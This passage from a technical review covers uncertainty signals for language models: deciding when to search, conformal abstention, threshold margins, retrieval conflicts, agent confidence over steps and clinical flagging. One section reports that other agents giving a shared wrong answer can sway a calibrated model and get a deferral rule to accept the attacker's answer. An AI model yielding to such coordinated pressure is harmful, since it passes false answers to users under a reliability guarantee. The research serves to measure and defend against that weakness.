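A model can also decide for itself when to search. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues tried an early form of this, using instructions and examples to show the model how to write a search command in the middle of its answer. This method scored 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0% for the rule based on token probability. Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models directly whether a question required a search. The 7-billion-parameter model answered yes for only 0.1% of questions, although searching would have raised its accuracy by 13 percentage points. The 72-billion-parameter model answered yes for 51%, and searching only for those questions made it almost as accurate as searching for every question (38.5% against 38.8%).

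That difference suggests that larger models are better at judging when to search, though the evidence comes from only two models. Both experiments relied on prompting, and the models they used are now old. Newer models can learn during training to call a search engine as a tool, so the early failures are weak evidence about how well newer models decide when to search. A useful test would compare their decisions with a token-probability rule on the same questions, including some about facts that changed after training.

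## Using the signals to withhold an answer or call for a check

An unnecessary search causes a short delay, but an unnecessary refusal deprives the user of a correct answer, and an unnecessary check takes up someone's time. A score used to decide whether an answer reaches the user therefore has to be more accurate than one used only to trigger a search. Its value depends on how common errors are as well as how well it detects them.

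### What a flag does to 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a threshold flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It flags 70 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so 28% of the 250 flagged answers are wrong. Of the 750 answers that pass, 30 are wrong, or 4%. The table compares this case with one in which errors are rarer and one in which the threshold flags a smaller share of them.

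| | 100 wrong, 70% caught | 20 wrong, 70% caught | 100 wrong, 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 250 | 210 | 220 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 28% | 7% | 18% |
| Error rate without the flag | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 4% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Right answers flagged per error caught | 2.6 | 14 | 4.5 |

When errors are rarer, the system flags about as many answers but catches only 14 errors instead of 70. The last row shows how much worse a false answer must be than a missing right one for withholding every flagged answer to be worthwhile.

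Self-consistent errors could explain the 40% catch rate. If 43 of the 100 wrong answers are repeated in every sample, a score based on disagreement misses all of them, and catching 70% of the other 57 gives about 40. Lowering the threshold would not catch those 43 unless the system flagged every unanimous answer.

A person can check the flagged answers and keep the correct ones, which would be lost if all flagged answers were withheld. In the first case, a perfect checker would leave 30 wrong answers in 1,000. A checker who missed one in five of the flagged errors would leave 44.

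### Setting the threshold

The simplest method is to score a few hundred marked answers and choose the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a target. Another method is to accept a fixed share of answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) includes this as a baseline, setting the threshold at the median uncertainty so that about half of the marked answers pass. A fixed share makes the number of checks predictable but does not limit the error rate.

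A low error rate on a small marked set may be luck. To allow for this, one can add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality,

√(log(1/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of accepted marked answers, δ is the tolerated chance that the limit fails, and the logarithm is natural. For a 5% chance of failure, the margin is 7 percentage points with 300 accepted answers and 2.2 points with 3,000. If 3% of the 300 were wrong, the operator could claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 10%. *COIN* (2025) uses confidence bounds to set a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen level with high probability. Anyone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one generally needs a larger margin.

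### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods, which Nguyen and colleagues used to form sets of answer options, can also limit how many wrong answers reach users, if future questions resemble the marked ones. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied one to agreement across samples. Their system generates the model's most likely answer and ten random samples, then asks the model how similar each sample is to that answer. It withholds the answer if too few samples match. The required number of matches is the lowest one for which

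(wrong answers given + 1) / (marked questions + 1) ≤ target.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next question as an error in advance. The rule guarantees that, on average, the share of new questions answered wrongly will not exceed the target.

The main test used Google's Gemini Pro on puzzles that ask when someone could have visited a place, given a list of sightings. The table shows the results for a target of 10% and 3,200 marked questions. The last row follows from the other two.

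| | Agreement with ten samples | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered wrongly | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| Answers withheld | 11.2% | 21.9% |
| Error rate among answers given | 7.3% | 10.8% |

Both scores meet the target, but when the system uses log-probability, more than 10% of the answers users see are wrong. This is possible because the target limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. Agreement does better than log-probability on these puzzles, where some answers are long, but the two scores perform about equally well on trivia questions with short answers.

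The guarantee also depends on the grading. A language model graded the puzzle answers. After a hand check of 100 of them, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues estimated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured rate. With a measured rate of 6.5%, the true rate could therefore be as high as 11.5%, which is above the target.

Small marked sets can make the rule very cautious. With 15 marked questions, it allows no wrong answers, because one would give 2/16, or 12.5%. The system then withheld 58% of its answers on average. With 20 questions, the rule allows one wrong answer, and the system withheld 14%. With 3,200 questions, the extra 1 made almost no difference.

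A guarantee doesn't help the score detect confident errors, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge. If the model gives a wrong answer that matches all ten samples on 12% of questions, it can meet a 10% error target only by withholding every answer.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, instead set a limit on errors among the answers given. Apart from small corrections, their lower bound on the share of given answers that are correct is

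(share of right answers kept × accuracy before withholding) / share of questions answered.

For the first case in the table of 1,000 answers, this is 0.80 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 0.96, which corresponds to the 4% error rate. The derivation treats accuracy on the marked set as the exact accuracy on future questions, but with 100 marked answers and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 points, so the bound is less certain than it looks.

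A bound can also be valid when the uncertainty score is poor. In tests on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.63 over six datasets, compared with 0.66 for perplexity and 0.79 for Xu and colleagues' own score, which uses hidden states and training on marked answers. On TruthfulQA, semantic entropy scored 0.44, so withholding the most uncertain answers there would tend to remove right answers more readily than wrong ones. Even with their own score, Xu and colleagues report that on average only 75% of the answers that were not withheld were correct. Like any rejection accuracy, that figure also depends on the model's starting accuracy.

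### When the guarantee lapses

Conformal guarantees assume that the marked questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption holds if both sets are drawn at random from the same stream of questions. If a library sets its threshold using questions about normal opening hours, the guarantee no longer applies when people start asking about holiday closures.

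Changing the model's settings can also break the assumption. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) considers changes in temperature and in quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision. After such a change, the standard guarantee no longer holds, although the error rate may rise, fall or stay about the same.

A threshold set without retrieved documents could become less reliable when the model reads a false one. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found a similar effect with answers from other agents. Researchers calibrated models that answered alone, then showed them the other agents' answers. When all the other agents gave the same wrong answer, the share of option sets that contained the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. The study also tested a rule that decides whether to act or pass the question to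 a person. When the other agents had changed the model's answer, the rule accepted the attacker's answer 12% of the time if several models pooled their predictions, and 71% of the time for a single 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

If the new questions are available in advance, an operator can partly correct for the change. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) weights the marked questions by how closely they resemble the new ones. On multiple-choice questions from new subjects, this brought the results closer to the guarantee. The method needs enough new questions to estimate how they differ from the marked ones, but it doesn't need their answers.

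An operator may also want a guarantee that the system will answer some minimum share of questions, since a system can meet any limit on errors by refusing almost everything. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that guaranteeing both the minimum share and the error limit requires much more data. Near the limit of what the system can achieve, halving the safety margin takes about four times as many marked answers. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method could certify both guarantees in 583 when it was given the exact change in the questions, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the change. Both guarantees held in every setting it certified. The method did not certify a threshold carried over from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles.

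### Actions triggered by a conflict

When a document conflicts with the model's memory, a system can withhold the answer, look for another source, or show the user both answers and where they came from. Withholding every such answer would often be a mistake. In the earlier example with good documents, the document was right in 79% of conflicts. If the model followed the document each time, a system that withheld all of these answers would withhold nearly four right ones for every wrong one.

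Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, use a conflict score to train a model to decline questions. Two small networks attached to the model each estimate whether there is support for an answer, one using the question alone and the other using the question and the retrieved passages. Each divides a total of 1 between support, lack of support and uncertainty. The score is

support from memory × lack of support from documents + lack of support from memory × support from documents.

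Suppose memory gives 0.7 for support, 0.1 for lack of support and 0.2 for uncertainty, while the documents give 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The conflict score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the network reading the documents instead puts most of the weight on uncertainty, giving 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, the score falls to 0.11.

The score doesn't compare the answers, so it can miss conflicts like the one in the library example. If memory strongly supports 4 p.m. and the page strongly supports 5 p.m., both networks may output high support. If each outputs 0.90 for support and 0.05 for lack of support, the score is only 0.09. The training labels add to the problem because they define support by whether the retrieved passages contain the right answer, even for the network that sees only the question.

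ERA is also not a threshold applied to finished answers. Shin and colleagues use the score to give some training examples more weight, multiplying part of the training penalty by

1 + conflict × (1 − uncertainty about the documents).

The weight is 1.35 in the first example and 1.02 in the second, so the model learns more from cases where the networks disagree and the documents seem informative.

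For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the published ratios imply that about 295 of every 1,000 test questions were unanswerable, meaning the model did not know the answer and the passages did not contain it. ERA declined about 440 questions, about half of them answerable, and 32% of the answers it gave were wrong. An earlier method that also trains a model to decline questions declined about 365, and 46% of its answers were wrong. Shin and colleagues also report that 91% of the answers that a simple token-probability threshold accepted were right, but their other figures for that threshold imply about 46%, so the comparison with token probability needs rechecking.

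*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for conflicts before the model writes its final answer. Its main detector compares the retrieved documents in pairs, so five documents need ten comparisons. A small classifier judges each pair and sends low-confidence cases to a language model. On a set of mostly artificial conflicts, 92% of the pairs the detector flagged did conflict, and it found 86% of all the conflicts. The system then ranks the sources if they disagree about a fact, prefers the newest if the fact has changed, or presents all sides if the question is a matter of opinion.

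A separate check compares the model's answers with and without the documents. In a test on 100 questions, the check was right 81% of the time. It found 77% of the conflicts, and 84% of its alarms were genuine. These figures imply that about half of the questions involved a conflict. If only 10% did, about 37% of its alarms would be genuine. The system follows the documents whenever this check finds a conflict, so it would still repeat the misprinted closing time from the library leaflet.

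ConflictRAG answered 66% to 71% of questions correctly across three datasets. This was 5.3 to 6.1 points more than the best competing method, which asked a language model to find and resolve conflicts in one prompt. A language model graded the answers and seemed to prefer those with notes about conflicts and sources. Removing those notes before grading reduced the lead to between 3.1 and 3.7 points. These results support detecting conflicts between documents, but they don't show how much the memory check contributes, because Wang and colleagues did not test the system without that check.

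### Confidence over an agent's many steps

When an agent is working on a task, a signal can trigger a check partway through, before a mistake affects later steps. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed, and compared this stated confidence with a baseline that used only the step number. The tasks were answering HotpotQA questions, with up to six steps of searching and answering, and doing household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation, with up to 50 steps. The table gives AUROCs for telling steps in successful runs from steps in failed ones.

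| Agent and task | Stated confidence | Step number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The small lead for stated confidence on HotpotQA was not statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. In the household tasks, successful runs tended to finish early, while failed ones continued towards the 50-step limit, so the step number helped to tell them apart. Llama's stated confidence was higher in failed runs than in successful ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually finished the HotpotQA questions in two or three steps, and the step number ranked its runs no better than guessing (0.495). Its stated confidence ranked them better than the step number did, but was much too high.

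Confidence went from too low in early steps to too high in late ones, a change hidden by averaging over all the steps. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5's stated probability of success was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A single correction fitted to all the steps reduced the average calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. In the last ten steps of the household tasks, Qwen3.5 overstated its chance of success by 42 points and Llama by 83. A rule that called for a check only when confidence was low would therefore miss many failing runs.

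Checking each action for low confidence would not have exposed the first mistake either. The two household agents' confidence in their first wrong action averaged about 0.85. Only 10% of Qwen3.5's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded.

Lin and colleagues did not test semantic entropy or any other sampling signal, so their results are not evidence for or against using one with agents. Their baseline, the step number, is still a useful comparison for such signals, because if failed runs are longer, any score that tends to rise or fall as steps accumulate can look like a good warning. For example, the product of an agent's confidence in each step tends to shrink as the run continues. For Qwen3.5 on the household tasks, this product had an AUROC of 0.732, no better than the step number.

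Disagreement is also harder to interpret for actions than for facts. An agent looking for a cup might search the cupboard in one sample and the sink in another, and both could be sensible. A sampling test for agents would need to distinguish equally good plans from real uncertainty. Generating several actions at every step would also add up to a lot of extra computation over a long task.

### Trials with real users

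The results above all come from test datasets, which do not show how people respond to a flag. In medicine, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready to use as a safety gate and recommends sending low-confidence outputs to clinicians. It supports the gate with the 2024 experiments, not a clinical trial. It also reports that, as of September 2025, clinical use of language models was limited to supervised pilots, most reports came from vendors, and prospective studies of patient outcomes were sparse.

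In one study it cites, GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for a sample of 100 emergency department visits, and 42% of them contained a hallucination. If a flag caught 70% of such summaries and also flagged 20% of the others, it would flag 410 of every 1,000 summaries, and 126 of the remaining 590 (21%) would still contain a hallucination. Clinicians would still have to read every summary carefully. Newer models may make fewer errors, but GPT-4's results show that a flag that works well on short answers may not be enough for long documents.

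Human checking may also help less than expected. The same article describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their accuracy, although the model scored 90% on its own. Flags could also help little if clinicians ignore them, and could do harm if clinicians read unflagged answers less carefully.

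A hospital could start by running a trigger in shadow mode, recording its decisions without showing them to staff. The article reports that hospitals already test new models this way. Comparing the recorded flags with clinicians' corrections would show what share of errors the trigger catches and how many false alarms it raises on real cases. Measuring how flags change clinicians' decisions would require a randomised trial in which only some clinicians see them. The trial should count errors in both flagged and unflagged answers and record the time spent on checks.
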